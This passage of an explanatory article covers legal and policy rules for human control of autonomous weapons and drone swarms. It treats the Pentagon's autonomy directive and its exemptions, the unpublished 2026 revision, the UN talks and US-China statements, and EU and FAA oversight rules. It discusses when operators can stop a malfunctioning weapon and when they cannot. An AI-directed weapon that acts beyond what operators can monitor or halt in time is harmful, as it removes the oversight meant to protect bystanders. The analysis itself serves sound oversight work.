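Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. By these definitions, the five drones that attacked a tank in Maryland were semi-autonomous, while the Swedish drone that chose its own vehicle was autonomous.

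The directive mainly requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot, and it defines an autonomous weapon as a system that needs no operator after activation. The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS also said that, according to the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop", but the published text contains no such rule.

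No official definition specifies which levels of human judgment are appropriate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 American statement that the wording is deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation. One policy can therefore cover both a ship's gun and a drone that hunts tanks, but it is hard for an outsider to show that a particular weapon breaks the rule.

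The rules also require a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is especially relevant to swarms. The controls must include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

An autonomous weapon normally needs two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before the armed forces start to use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. They check the design, the test plans or results, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and the legal advice. A major change to the software or the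 intended targets requires new reviews. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the process if there is an urgent military need.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from these reviews.

| Exempt weapon | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | They have no autonomous mode |
| Defences for staffed bases and crewed ships, aircraft or vehicles | An operator supervises; they target equipment and intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" |
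| Defences for deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles | An operator supervises; they target equipment |
| Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some jammers | They target equipment |

These weapons still have to meet the directive's requirements on testing and human judgment. Limiting their targets to equipment reduces the danger to people but doesn't remove it, because equipment can have people inside, like the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. The third exemption could cover a swarm that defends other drones, and it does not require the attack to be fast or large.

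The second exemption allows for cases where an operator may have no time to approve each interception. But the directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that operators can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even after a malfunction. Suppose a defence system fires every two seconds, and its operator needs seven seconds from the first shot to notice a mistake and stop it. The system will fire four times. That damage is acceptable if all the targets are birds, but not if one is an airliner. So whether the weapon fits the definition depends on what it might hit by mistake, as well as on whether the operator can stop it.

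### When the target group breaks up

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is especially unclear for swarms. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then find and attack the tanks one by one, or whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

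This becomes a serious problem as time passes. A tank moving at 30 km/h can travel 10 km in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 km². Other vehicles of the same type may be in that area, including some that have surrendered or belong to another army.

The article also suggests that broad categories such as "any armored vehicle" might not count as a specific target group, but the directive expressly excludes general classes of target and even a particular model of tank. A swarm that searches the circle for anything resembling the original tanks would therefore be selecting its own targets, and would normally need the senior reviews. The text doesn't settle whether the same applies to a drone that has continuously tracked one of the original tanks, which an operator did select as part of the group.

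### The missing revision

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have finished one without releasing it. The 2023 text is still the latest public version.

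The memorandum calls for an update that respects the chain of command, but it neither protects nor removes the phrase about human judgment. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to "take corrective action as needed". This definition assumes that a person or another system can still reach the weapon in time to correct it.

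In their paper for CSIS, Bondar and Mande want the revision's definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that chooses targets and directs drones, as well as the drones themselves. This would matter for a swarm in which no single drone selects the target. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that removing people from these decisions would make it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried about the revision but wanted Congress to put the human role into law.

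A defence bill would partly achieve that. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on its progress in committee. According to NOTUS, the Senate version would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would require it to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. But the bill uses the directive's phrase without defining it.

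In October, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding agreement by 2026. It would ban autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and can't be used in line with the laws of war, and regulate other autonomous weapons.

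Most countries support some kind of agreement. A General Assembly resolution on the subject passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to three, with 15 abstentions. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so a few governments can block a text that most others accept. Definitions have been another obstacle. Hepworth and colleagues note that China publicly supported a ban in 2018, but defined the banned weapons by criteria so implausible that hardly any real weapon would have met them.

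The group of experts that leads the talks has also moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is closer to the American wording. People who disagree about what the new phrase requires could still sign the same text. A government could argue that, in a saturation attack, the appropriate judgement is the decision to switch the system on. A supporter of stricter rules could reply that someone must still be able to switch it off in time.

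The group completed its report for the treaty's review conference in September 2026, and critics considered the report watered down. The conference, which met from 16 to 20 November, also works by consensus. Even after a decision there to negotiate, governments would still have to agree on a text, which would bind only those that joined.

### What the United States and China said in November

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Afterwards, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes China's account, which was that the two countries should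 keep AI "always under human control".

These statements are weaker than they sound. A person is "involved" if they approve every strike, but also if they only switch on an automatic defence in the morning and leave it running. "Under human control" seems stricter, but China's statement was about AI in general, and neither side explained which decisions a person must make or how long they must have to make them. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi had reached a narrower and clearer understanding that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

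### The human oversight duty in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. For civil systems that the law classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires designs that let people oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when something goes wrong
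- remain aware that they may trust it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The duty was due to apply from August 2026. Under the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments, it applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the act, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that have their own EU safety rules.

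Different rules apply to different parts of the earthquake swarm. The software that decides where rescuers should go first would probably count as high-risk, because the list of high-risk systems includes those that set priorities for emergency services. The operator, who has three seconds per square, could press a stop button but could hardly interpret the output correctly, so the design might well fail Article 14. The software that keeps the drones from colliding comes mainly under aviation law, and Article 14 does not apply to it directly.

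The last two abilities on the list depend on a person being able to act before the harm is done. The words "appropriate and proportionate" leave some room for faster systems, but the act doesn't specify how much. A safe halt can also be hard to define for a swarm, since stopping is sometimes more dangerous than continuing.

The problem largely doesn't arise in two of the strongest civil cases for decentralised control. A battery that follows a fixed droop formula isn't AI under the act, because people wrote the whole rule. Software used only for cybersecurity, such as filters against traffic floods, doesn't count as a safety component of critical infrastructure, so it normally falls outside that high-risk category.

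### One pilot and many drones

In the United States, section 107.35 of the federal aviation regulations forbids anyone to act as pilot or observer for more than one small drone at a time. The pilot must also be able to direct the drone throughout the flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive the one-drone limit, and drone shows fly under such waivers.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed that a "flight coordinator" oversee highly automated aircraft flying beyond the pilot's sight. The coordinator would give them simple commands instead of steering them, and the company operating them would carry more of the responsibility. This approach assumes that each aircraft can avoid immediate dangers by itself, while the coordinator has time to handle slower problems, such as closed airspace or worsening weather. If many aircraft needed help at once, their requests would queue up, as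 they did for Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut.

European law deals more directly with flights in which nobody can intervene. Regulation 2019/947 defines an autonomous operation as one in which the drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". It prohibits such operations in the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no prior permission. A drone on a pre-planned route may fly in that category if its pilot can take over.

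An operator therefore normally needs an authorisation to fly an autonomous swarm, and this is based on a risk assessment. The assessment covers matters such as who is on the ground, what else is in the air and what happens if the link fails. The authority can then require an empty landing area or a lower altitude before the flight, while there is still time to discuss these conditions.
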